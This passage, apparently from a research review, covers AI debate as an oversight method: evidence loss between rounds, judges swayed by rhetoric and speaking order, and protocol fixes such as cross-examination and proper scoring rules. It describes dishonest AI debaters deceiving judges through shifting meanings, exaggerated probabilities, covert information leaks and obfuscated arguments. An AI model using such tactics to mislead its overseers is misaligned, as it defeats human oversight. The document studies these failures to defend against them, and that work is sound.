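To test whether agents lose facts simply by rewriting their answers, Wan and colleagues also ran three rounds in which the agents did not interact. GPT-4.1 lost 19.2% of the critical facts on news topics in these rounds, compared with 67.8% in the discussion. Most of its loss therefore came from reading and answering other agents. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but hardly changed how many facts they retained.

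The surviving facts were also more general than the lost ones, scoring 2.73 on a five-point scale of abstraction, compared with 2.33. GPT-5 judged whether someone who knew only the surviving facts would get a misleading picture of the issue. It found that they would for 31.0% of moral dilemmas and 33.9% of news topics after the first round, and for 64.5% and 58.4% after the third. The picture could be wrong even if every surviving fact was true, because the missing details had qualified them.

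In another test, Wan and colleagues chose moral cases that a single model judged correctly when it had the full background. After a discussion, the group judged 19.2% of them incorrectly. Lost evidence is a plausible cause, but the agents also began with incomplete facts and assigned positions, and either could have caused the errors.

These figures all measure what agents still mention in each round. A judge who reads the full transcript can still find a fact that the agents have dropped by the third round. The loss matters most for judges who see only the last round or a summary, judges who take the closing speeches as a fair account of the debate, and agents that work from recent messages.

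In *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), agents could see only the previous turn and the solution the group had last voted for, so they could not go back to the original argument later in the discussion. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B discussed each task for seven turns. On reasoning and knowledge questions, 411 of 5,486 discussions got worse after the first turn and 286 got better. The other 87% ended with the same score they started with. Groups recovered a right answer they had dropped in only 18.5% to 45.4% of cases, depending on the set of questions.

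Becker and colleagues asked eight experts to examine 170 excerpts from discussions that had deteriorated. The most common fault, found in 60 excerpts, was a lack of progress, such as repetition or going in circles. Repetition alone can't change an answer, but agents with nothing new to add often proposed small changes that made the solution worse. The experts saw no excerpts from successful discussions, so their counts don't show whether repetition is more common in failed ones.

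### When the speeches make the judge worse

In both of those studies, the agents decide among themselves. When a judge decides instead, the most direct way to find out what the speeches contribute is to remove them. Elasky and Nakasako, who also worked on *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with consultancy and with a condition in which the judge saw only the proposed answers. The weaker GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The tasks were programming problems and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Debaters chose their own answers, and the judge could accept both, one or neither.

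The experiments compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, which combined two sets of tasks, two pairs of models, one or two proposed answers, and either the first speech a debater wrote or the best of four. The judge was less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 conditions, equally accurate in 4 and more accurate in 1. It did as well or better in nearly every condition when it saw only the answers. Seeing a stronger model's answers helped the judge, but the arguments about them did not measurably improve its accuracy.

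This happened because the speeches made the judge accept wrong answers. On programming problems with two GPT-5-mini debaters, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers the judge accepted as correct) was 30% when the judge saw only the answers, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both debaters were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate.

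These failures affect a minority of the problems, because both debaters were right 82% of the time. Across all problems, adding a debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge would have given from the answers alone, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. So out of every 100 verdicts, debate worsened about 16 and improved at most 5. Consultancy changed only 4.6% of verdicts.

When both answers are wrong, the judge loses its own justified doubt rather than a correct claim about the solution, since neither debater has made one. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. The judge could be double counting. If a model writes a wrong program and then three paragraphs defending it, the paragraphs come from the same mistaken source as the program, so they add little evidence about whether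 it works unless the judge can check them. But the judge may also have found individual arguments convincing, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

It also doesn't test whether speaking last helps a debater, because both debaters wrote their speeches for each round at the same time, without seeing each other's.

### What 369 human judges did

Liu and colleagues tested whether the way a debater argues can sway people when the facts stay the same. Each judge read one debate about one of four detective stories, without having read the story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They alternated for six speeches in all, presenting facts, arguing their case and rebutting the other side. The study had 369 judges after excluding people who failed a comprehension check or read too fast.

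In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used one of four rhetorical techniques in its arguments and rebuttals. Some debaters kept returning to the facts from their opening speech, which the study calls anchoring. Others used logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or extra words. Debaters used each technique equally often for the right side and the wrong side.

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a technique, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of this gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side using a technique. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so an effect of some kind is well supported. The estimates for single techniques are much less certain, because only 72 to 76 judges saw each one:

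| Technique | Shift towards the side using it (points) |
|---|---|
| Extra words | 11.1 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 |
| Jargon | 7.2 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 |

None of these four shifts is statistically significant by itself. The shift from extra words came closest, but the wordier debaters also gave one more supporting reason, so even a significant result would not have isolated the effect of length.

Two features of the design probably make the shift larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues first showed the debates to six AI judges, and kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of them towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or complain about padding, which a debate is supposed to allow.

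Even without manipulation, the judges were poor at finding the culprit. About 51% of their verdicts in the four ordinary debates were right, roughly what guessing between the two suspects would achieve. The study shows that style can change human verdicts, but these judges had little accuracy for it to reduce.

### A preference for the first speaker?

The human judges appeared to favor the side that spoke first, which is the opposite of what we would expect if later text buried earlier claims. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. In the debates without manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%.

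Liu and colleagues' design doesn't separate speaking order from the stories, although they state that it separates order from the other factors. The debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and the diamond necklace, and always second in those about a briefcase and a trophy. The comparison between 63% and 41% therefore also compares two pairs of stories, and one pair may have produced easier debates.

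Accuracy varied widely from story to story. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, 72% were right about the quarterback, 66% about the necklace, 51% about the trophy and 29% about the briefcase. The trophy and briefcase stories had the same speaking order, yet the 22-point gap between them is as large as the supposed effect of order.

Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the two pairs of stories were about equally hard for people who read the original text in full. Counting only the guilty votes for the two suspects in each debate, these readers picked the culprit 84% of the time for the quarterback and 53% for the necklace, compared with 58% for the briefcase and 86% for the trophy. The debates, however, contained only selected facts, and an AI debater may have made a better case for one suspect than for another.

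The six AI judges leaned the other way on the same four ordinary debates, choosing the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts. This sample is too small to establish a preference for later text, but it is a reason not to assume that people and models share the same bias. Researchers would have to run each story in both orders to find out.

### What has been shown about buried claims

The loss of evidence between rounds is the best established of the three mechanisms, because Wan and colleagues measured it directly and included a control without interaction. However, they studied consensus debates, so their results apply to a judge only if the judge relies on what the later rounds repeat.

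Experiments have shown that order affects AI judges, but not that they consistently give early passages less weight. The human results point towards an advantage for speaking first, if they show any effect of order. Double counting of repeated arguments is still an inference. It would explain why speeches by mistaken debaters made a judge more credulous, but none of these experiments varied how often an argument was repeated and measured the effect on the verdict.

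A direct test would keep a correct claim fixed and change only the text after it. Researchers could follow the claim with nothing, with irrelevant text, with one argument for the error, with the same argument in six different wordings, or with six different arguments. If irrelevant text lowered the judge's confidence in the claim, that would show that distance alone does harm. If six wordings of one argument lowered it more than a single wording did, that would show that the judge double counts. None of the experiments described here does this.

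The AI verdicts collected by Liu and colleagues come closest. In the quarterback and necklace stories, the debater with the right answer spoke first. Sixteen altered versions of these debates kept that debater's speeches word for word and changed only the opponent's arguments and rebuttals. The six AI judges were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the two original debates and 19 of 96 on the altered ones. GPT-5.4 was right about both originals and wrong about all 16 altered versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stayed right on all 8 altered versions of the quarterback debate.

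A correct claim can therefore lose only because the opposing text changed, even when the judge is a recent model. The figures don't measure how often this happens, because the researchers kept only debates that had swayed at least one of these same judges. The altered speeches also alternated with the honest debater's, so the experiment did not test how much text a claim can survive.

### Showing the judge less

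Removing the speeches is the easiest remedy, and Elasky and Nakasako's results support it for tasks like theirs. It works only if the judge can assess an answer directly, as a model can by reading a program. If the judge knows the source material only through the debaters' quotes, removing the speeches also removes the evidence. In the detective debates, for example, the judges would have had only two names to choose between.

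Even when a judge needs the debate, a builder can first ask it for a verdict on the answers alone. If the verdict changes after the judge reads the speeches, the change is worth checking. In the programming experiment, about three-quarters of such changes were for the worse, so keeping the original verdicts would have been better.

A less drastic option is to shorten the transcript. Sanayei and colleagues tested four models on *Twelve Angry Men*. The models' average correlation with the formula was 0.25 on the act with 11 arguments, but 0.10 and −0.02 on the acts with 39 and 33. When the models were given examples, the averages were 0.43, 0.33 and 0.28. The acts differ in content too, but the models also did better on short debates about other topics than on the long acts.

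The method of shortening a transcript matters as much as the amount cut. Summaries are risky because agents that restate a discussion tend to keep general statements and drop the specific facts that qualify them. Removing repetitions or whole late rounds leaves the original evidence intact. Developers can also impose word limits on debaters during training.

### Swapping the order

If the debaters speak simultaneously, a builder can show the judge the same debate twice, once with each debater first, and accept the verdict only if it stays the same. If they speak in turn, the debate has to be run again with the other side starting, because replies refer to earlier speeches. Conflicting verdicts should count as undecided, which could leave many cases open, since even GPT-5 was inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs.

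In Feng and colleagues' experiments, asking the judge to write down its criteria before comparing the texts reduced inconsistency by 16.1%, and using a panel of several judges reduced it by up to 15%. Across 13 models, the more consistent judges were also more accurate on two established benchmarks, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. Swapping the order of the texts also doesn't fix lost evidence or double counting, because the same facts are missing and the same points are repeated in either order.

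Warning judges about rhetorical tricks seems less promising, because distrusting a debater's style does not tell a judge whether the debater is right. Human judges who said they knew the technique used in their debate sided with the debater using it just as often as judges who did not. The 88 judges who correctly identified which side had used a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but they were no better at finding the culprit.

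### Stepping in when a discussion goes wrong

Becker and colleagues tried to repair discussions as they deteriorated. In one version, a fourth agent read the exchange after a harmful turn and gave feedback on what had gone wrong. On 373 exam questions, 36 discussions deteriorated and never recovered without this feedback, compared with 25 with it. Regenerating the harmful turn without feedback reduced the number to about 28, so most of the improvement may have come from the second try.

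Knowing when to intervene is the harder problem. One automatic detector, a model that compares the solutions from two successive turns, found half of the harmful turns, but only 11% of its alarms were correct. Acting on every alarm would interrupt about eight sound discussions for each one that needed help.

### Keeping a list of open claims

A list of claims addresses both lost evidence and double counting. Each entry would hold one claim, its evidence in the original wording, and any unanswered objection. Repeating an argument would not add an entry. In the numerical example, the judge would see two entries, a proof worth 20 to 1 and an argument worth 2 to 1, instead of seven speeches. The proof would no longer get lost among later speeches, but the judge could still misjudge its strength.

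Wan and colleagues proposed shared lists of evidence for this purpose but did not test them. The closest experimental evidence comes from Sanayei and colleagues. Their most successful method had models write out which arguments attack or support each other before ranking them. On the short debates, the correlation was 0.29 with example rankings alone and 0.46 with examples that included this written analysis. The written analyses also contained errors. On a scale where 1 means a model found every link between arguments and invented none, the models averaged 0.71 on the short debates and 0.56 on the jury play.

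A judge who compiles the list could therefore leave out the objection that matters or merge two different arguments into one. If the debaters write the entries, each has an incentive to word its own claims to be hard to attack and its opponent's to be easy to attack. The list protects a claim only if the protocol fixes the wording so that neither side can change it later.

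## Rules that hold debaters to what they said

Even when the wording of a claim is fixed, a debater can decide later what it meant, depending on which part of the argument is under attack. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this happening in debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019.

People stood in for the AI systems. Two debaters who understood physics argued over a short, tricky problem before a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. In one problem, the judge had to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

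At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. This didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer, and debaters often repeated their best point in new words.

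The researchers then looked for failures and designed a rule against each one. Barnes and Christiano list the resulting rules in *Debate update*. Because the team had given up statistical comparisons in favour of faster trial and error, it supported each rule with examples and reasoning, not measured accuracy.

### Splitting an argument into claims

The first rule replaces free text with rounds:

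1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each lists objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection it receives. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.

The debate ends at a fixed depth or when no challenged objections remain. The judge then decides the last round, and its winner wins the whole debate. Changing the subject no longer helps, because a debater has to accept an objection or risk the whole debate on it. Both sides must also make a positive case, because the honest side had done worse when it could only attack the dishonest side's misleading framing of the problem.

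Recursion also leaves the judge with little to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a debate can settle a question, it can do so in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

What the judge should conclude from a concession is less clear. In their 2019 rules, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that a conceded objection would probably have succeeded. But a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, so even weak objections are worth making. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their instruction was wrong.

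Judges also had to assume that exactly one debater was honest, so they counted a claim as true if both sides accepted it, and a debater proven to have lied lost the debate. This makes honesty the best strategy if an honest debater beats every dishonest one more than half the time. But early in training, both debaters may be dishonest, and the rule does not ensure that the less dishonest one wins.

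### True claims that mislead

An argument can consist entirely of true claims and still support the wrong answer. Suppose a debater recommends a mountain road because it is 40 kilometres long and the valley road is 70. Both figures are right, but the mountain road is much slower. If the honest debater may challenge only individual claims, it cannot rebut this argument.

Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to every round: given the answers in this round, which overall answer is better? The honest debater can choose this question for the next round and argue that distance doesn't determine travel time. The judge then has to assess how several facts bear on a conclusion, which is harder than checking one of them.

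The revised rules also have debaters answer questions and the judge pick the better answer, rather than decide whether a statement is true. That can be unclear. "The King of France is bald" could be false or neither true nor false, since France has no king. If the question is "Is the King of France bald?", the answer "France has no king" beats both "yes" and "no". But the judge always picks a winner, even if both answers are wrong.

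### Asking an earlier copy what it meant

Recursion makes ambiguity more dangerous because each new round drops some of the context. In the prime-counting game, Alice could use a vague boundary to hide her extra prime. She could claim that there are five primes up to 10, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10", then count the number 5 in whichever half Bob attacks.

The remedy is cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no information about what has happened since or which branch of the argument is now in dispute. The opponent can then show the judge the question and answer.

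One of the physics debates shows why this matters. In turn 1, the dishonest debater claims that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. Suppose the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms and so has to displace 90 litres. At first, 80 litres of ice and 10 litres of trapped air are below the surface. After the air escapes, the ice sinks until 90 litres of it are below the surface, so its displacement has not changed.

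| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Ice and trapped air | No, it is 90 litres before and after | Yes |
| Ice alone | Yes, from 80 to 90 litres | No, the ice only replaces the air |

Neither meaning makes both steps of the argument correct. In an ordinary debate, the dishonest debater can use the second meaning to defend the increase and the first to defend the spill. Explaining this to a judge in a few hundred characters is difficult and did not work reliably in practice.

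With cross-examination, the honest debater asks the copy from turn 1 whether "the iceberg" includes the trapped air. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the step from the increase to the spill, and if it says yes, the honest debater attacks the increase. Suppose the copy says yes, but in turn 5 the dishonest debater defends the increase by pointing out that more ice is now under water. The honest debater can show the judge both statements, and the judge can see, without understanding the physics, that "the iceberg" included the air in turn 1 but excludes it in turn 5.

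The dishonest debater might try answering at random, but the rules let the opponent ask a moderate number of the debater's copies, such as ten, the same question and choose which answer to show. If two answers are equally likely, ten copies will give each answer at least once with a probability of 1 − 2/2¹⁰, or 99.8%. A copy can also refuse to commit itself, but the opponent can then show the refusal if the debater later relies on the claim.

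Questioning a saved copy of a debater keeps an early claim usable late in the debate. The judge doesn't have to remember turn 1 or search the transcript for it, because the honest debater can put a short clarification next to the claim now in dispute. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to show. Barnes told Filan in an interview that she had first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need in advance, but there were far too many possible branches. With a saved copy, debaters can wait to see which questions matter and ask only those.

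Letting the opponent choose among ten answers can also hurt an honest debater. If an honest copy gives a clumsy answer 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the ten is clumsy is about 40%, and the opponent can show the judge that one and leave out the rest. Showing all ten would reduce the problem but give the judge more to read.

Training may also be unstable. A dishonest debater benefits if its copies agree on a meaning that its opponent can't predict, but the opponent is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but can't coordinate secretly. They think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that every player would want to keep.

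The experiments could only approximate the rule, because researchers can't save a copy of a human debater. One substitute was to return to the earlier turn whenever an answer was surprising and replay the debate from there. Another was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also lets debate settle harder questions, in theory. Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can find the winner by trying every possible debate one at a time, using only enough memory for a single transcript. Barnes and colleagues report a proof that debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP, the class of questions for which a computer can check evidence for a "yes" in exponential time, even if the evidence is exponentially long.

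Their example is a computation with 2ⁿ steps whose memory is too large to describe in the transcript. The dishonest debater claims a wrong result, and the debaters repeatedly split the computation in half, as in the prime-counting game, until they disagree about a single step. In an ordinary debate, each description of the memory at a halfway point has to be vague, so the dishonest debater can reinterpret it to fit whichever half the other debater challenges.

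With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for any single bit of the memory at any step. If the copies answer consistently, it is as if the dishonest debater had written out the whole computation in advance, so the honest debater knows which half contains the error. The final step involves only a few bits, and the dishonest debater must either give the same bits as its copies, which lets the judge see that the step is wrong, or contradict them.

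Like the PSPACE result, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that such results mean a judge could trust the answer of a perfectly trained model, not that the judge could verify it. A reader objected that nobody can build a perfect player for such hard problems, so the results don't establish that any real system is safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what a training method would produce at its best.

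Barnes and Christiano later lowered their expectations. They argued that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. This class is roughly NP with a judge who may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake. A commenter on their post suggested a simpler protocol in which both debaters first write out their full arguments and may then quote each other. This also works, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

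### Paying to choose a branch

A judge who doesn't understand the subject can't choose well which objection the next round should examine, because they can only guess which of two experts has made the mistake. The debaters know more, but a dishonest one can keep steering the debate to the same irrelevant question. If the protocol picks between their choices at random, the debate may never reach a point the judge can decide.

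Barnes and Christiano make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim the debate examines next. If neither debater is willing to do so, the debate ends. If both are, the protocol picks one of them at random. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each choice deducts 0.05. An honest debater who knows where the error is can choose for six rounds, win, and finish with 0.70. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument for six rounds finds no error and finishes with −0.30.

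The payment per choice has to suit the length of the debate. At 0.05 per choice, payments over the thirty rounds needed for primes up to a billion would total 1.50, more than the win is worth. Payments also help only if the honest debater can find the error, which an obfuscated argument prevents. The British government's AI Security Institute notes that prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol meant to avoid such arguments, gives up counterarguments. The institute lists bringing them back, along with cross-examination, as an open problem.

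### Scoring stated probabilities

Debaters often can't be certain, so the rules let them state probabilities. This gives them a reason to exaggerate if only wins count. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. Whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time, 99.99% looks more accurate and the judge prefers the dishonest debater.

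A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because under it a debater gets the best average score by stating its real probability. One such rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the debater gave to what turned out to be the case. When the claim is true, the exaggeration gains ln(0.9999/0.98) = 0.0201 points over the honest answer. When it is false, the exaggeration loses ln(0.02/0.0001) = 5.298 points. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater's expected lead is

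98 × 0.0201 − 2 × 5.298 = −8.6

The dishonest debater still gains on 98 claims, but it loses far more on the other two. This works only if developers train debaters to maximise their expected score rather than their number of wins.

Separate probabilities can still misrepresent what a debater knows. Suppose an argument depends on both A and B being true, and the honest debater is sure that exactly one of them is false but doesn't know which. Giving each a probability of 50% wrongly suggests that both might be true. The rules therefore require debaters to condition later answers on earlier ones. The honest debater says that A has a 50% chance of being true and that, if A is true, B has a 0% chance.

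Scoring also requires the judge to make fine distinctions, usually without being able to look up the truth. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for physics problems, and the largest disagreement over a final claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence. A judge often has to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on such claims, which they think is probably unreasonable.

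### Quotations the judge can trust

Later researchers added a rule for debates about a text that the judge can't see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where debate helped the judges, a tool that the debaters didn't control checked their quotes against the text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tells debaters to mark quoted evidence and give the web address of its source.

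*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes an exact check on evidence in a system where two debaters argue over whether a video is a scam. A quotation passes if it appears as one unbroken passage in the named source, and a reference to an image passes if that frame was supplied to the system. Like cross-examination, this stops debaters from changing the record, which here is a source document rather than their own earlier statements.

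The check can't show whether the quotation means what the debater claims. If a video warns about swindlers who promise to double people's money in a week, the debater arguing that the video is a scam can quote the promise, and the quotation will pass. The judge in this system therefore also examines the original video. A judge with no access to the source depends on the opponent to quote the surrounding warning. The rule also helps little with questions like the iceberg problem, where the dispute is about reasoning rather than what a text contains.

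*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) bases the verdict on the debater's original solution to a mathematics problem, so a wrong answer still counts as wrong even if it is corrected during the debate. The judge must also reject any solution that cites an advanced outside result without a complete proof, because the debater might have invented the result.

A debater who makes only accurate statements can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. The debater reports a probability in each round, and the judge overrules only errors above a certain size. By shifting each report slightly, the debater can convey information about a matter the judge never asked about without reducing its chance of winning.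 Each shift reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's partial remedy is to look for a consistent bias across several rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

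## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Cross-examination and rewards for choosing a branch help an honest debater only if it knows which claim is false, not just that the conclusion is false. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had rules against most of the tricks they had seen, but dishonest debaters could still write obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a few wrong steps that neither side can identify, so the dishonest debater doesn't need to hide the errors.

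*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives an everyday example. A programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are either.

Reading more carefully can help a judge who forgets evidence or overlooks a rebuttal, but it would not solve this problem because the transcript contains no rebuttal. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The 2020 rules let the debaters choose which claim to examine because the judge can only guess, but with an obfuscated argument the debaters don't know which one to choose either. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the opponent can do no better than guess at random.

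A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the dishonest debater knows where the flaw is and its opponent doesn't. Irving replied that debate needs two similar models that can see each other's reasoning or context, so that neither can hide anything from the other. If one debater is much stronger, he expects it to find arguments that the other can't answer. But obfuscated arguments are a problem even when the debaters are equally strong and know the same things.

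### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. It is the product of two very large primes that nobody has published. Suppose two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048 is prime.

The honest debater says that it is not, and can show this with a quick test. One such test uses the fact that dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by an odd prime n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, though the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Some composite numbers pass this test, but any odd number that fails it is composite, and a computer can run it on a number with hundreds of digits almost instantly.

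The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. In the version that *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes, this debater divides the range of possible factors into many intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Since the number has only two prime factors, at most two of these claims are false. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but to refute the argument it has to say which one.

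For 91, a debater could find the interval containing a factor by searching. For RSA-2048, finding the right interval is as hard as finding the factor, because a debater who could always tell which interval contains a factor could split that interval in half, choose the correct half, and repeat. About a thousand halvings would identify the smaller prime exactly. The dishonest debater has split an easy question into subclaims that neither side can check.

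This removes the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that the debaters need to follow only one branch of an argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument has a million steps, but debaters who know which step is wrong need to write only 2,000: the original 1,000 and the 1,000 that justify the disputed step. If the honest debater doesn't know which step to dispute, it may have to go through all million.

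Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in a real debate. The dishonest debater can also claim that the proof behind the quick test contains an error it can't locate. But that proof is short, so the judge can check every line or reasonably expect an opponent to have found any error. The problem becomes serious when the honest argument is also too long to check.

### What random checks can find

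If nobody knows where the flaw is, the judge can only check steps at random. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, 20 random checks find the flaw 2% of the time, so passing those checks is weak evidence that the argument is sound. The table assumes that the judge starts out 50% confident that the argument has no flaw, and that a flawed argument has exactly one.

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw | Judge's confidence if every check passes |
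|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.03% |
| 20 | 2% | 50.5% |
| 500 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 950 | 95% | 95.2% |

Repeating the debate many times during training doesn't solve this. If each debate ends with the judge checking one step, the flaw makes a dishonest debater with this argument lose only about once in 1,000 debates, and the judge's mistakes can hide that small penalty. Suppose the judge recognises every false step but wrongly rejects 1% of true ones. An honest debater then loses 1.0% of debates and the dishonest one loses 1.1%.

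The judge also can't conclude much from each step looking right. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the probability that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.9% sure of every step.

### Why honest arguments look the same

A judge could reject all obfuscated arguments if some feature set them apart from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano looked for such a feature but didn't find one. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, it is complicated, and the judge hears one debater say that the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it and the other say that it probably has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step it checks in the dishonest one.

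Researchers have considered two possible signs that an argument is obfuscated, but honest arguments can show both. The first is that the argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to its answer. Experts often reach an answer through shortcuts and intuition, and then have to write out a much longer argument for a judge who doesn't share them. The second is that the argument is long and depends on every step being right. This is true of many honest arguments too, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

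A commenter suggested the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but she worried the reasons for suspicion would be hard to explain to the judge. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, without being able to prove it. She told Filan that she might notice a suspicious argument in mechanics, where reasoning about energy tends to be simpler than reasoning about forces, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics.

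The designer of a debate system can always make the judge reject long arguments that a single error would overturn. This improves soundness (a dishonest debater with a wrong answer cannot win) but harms completeness (an honest debater with a correct answer can win), because the judge also rejects correct claims that have only this kind of support. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol against undetectable flaws that makes this trade-off. The protocol rejects arguments that a single error would overturn because it has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

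### The physics debates

The evidence that obfuscated arguments occur outside cryptography comes from debates between people. Besides icebergs, Barnes and Christiano studied questions about a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but missed at least one easy physics problem, so the debated problems were hard for them.

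As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. They drew several of these arguments as trees, in which each claim rests on the claims below it. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than checking every claim. One reader noticed that in the ball problem, the honest debater assigned the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

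The honest arguments were large too. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. A third had more than 20 claims with only one branch finished. In that one, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined a particular claim, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

The two sides' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about 4 percentage points, but a difference this small can still decide the debate. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims and each is 96% likely, the conclusion is only 29% likely. On one of these claims, the honest debater might say 99.9% and the dishonest one 96%. If each debater is scored by the logarithm of their probability, the honest debater gets the better expected score only if the judge is at least 98.9% confident in the claim,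 so a judge who is 97% confident in a true claim still favours the dishonest debater.

This evidence is informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that it hadn't demonstrated the problem in a way that should necessarily convince others. The team also hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. It was less clear how much obfuscation helped in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater already had easier ways to confuse the judge.

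In the 2025 discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes raised further doubts about her own results. She thought her method of building obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim, depending on how the debaters' knowledge is structured. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But people may not be naturally good at obfuscation, and a model trained to win debates might be better at it.

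### How far the judge's trust can reach

The PSPACE and NEXP results raised the hope that debate could verify arguments far too large for anyone to write out. But a debate follows only one path through an argument, and the judge can learn something about the whole argument from that path only if the honest debater would have found any flaw in it.

Debaters with limited computing power can't guarantee that they will find the flaw in an argument, so Barnes and Christiano lowered their expectations from PSPACE to MA. Under MA, the judge can trust essentially only what a debater could verify with its own computation. Such questions may not need a complicated debate, because a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step of both sides' written arguments. The arguments could still be too long for a person to check unaided, but they would have to be small compared with the computation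 used in training.

This excludes much of what a capable model might know. An expert can be justified in being 90% confident in an answer without being able to write a step-by-step argument that a layperson could verify. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that a model trusts because it worked throughout training. To defend it, the model could claim that the rule worked well on each half of the training data and let the opponent challenge either half. But neither debater is likely to remember how well the rule worked on every example, so the opponent can't tell which half to challenge. Translation poses a similar problem when a model has learned a language only by reading it, without translated examples.

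*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to match the result of examining the whole argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, so a developer who relied on debate in one would need a reason to think that obfuscated arguments don't win debates.

### Whether silence from the opponent counts

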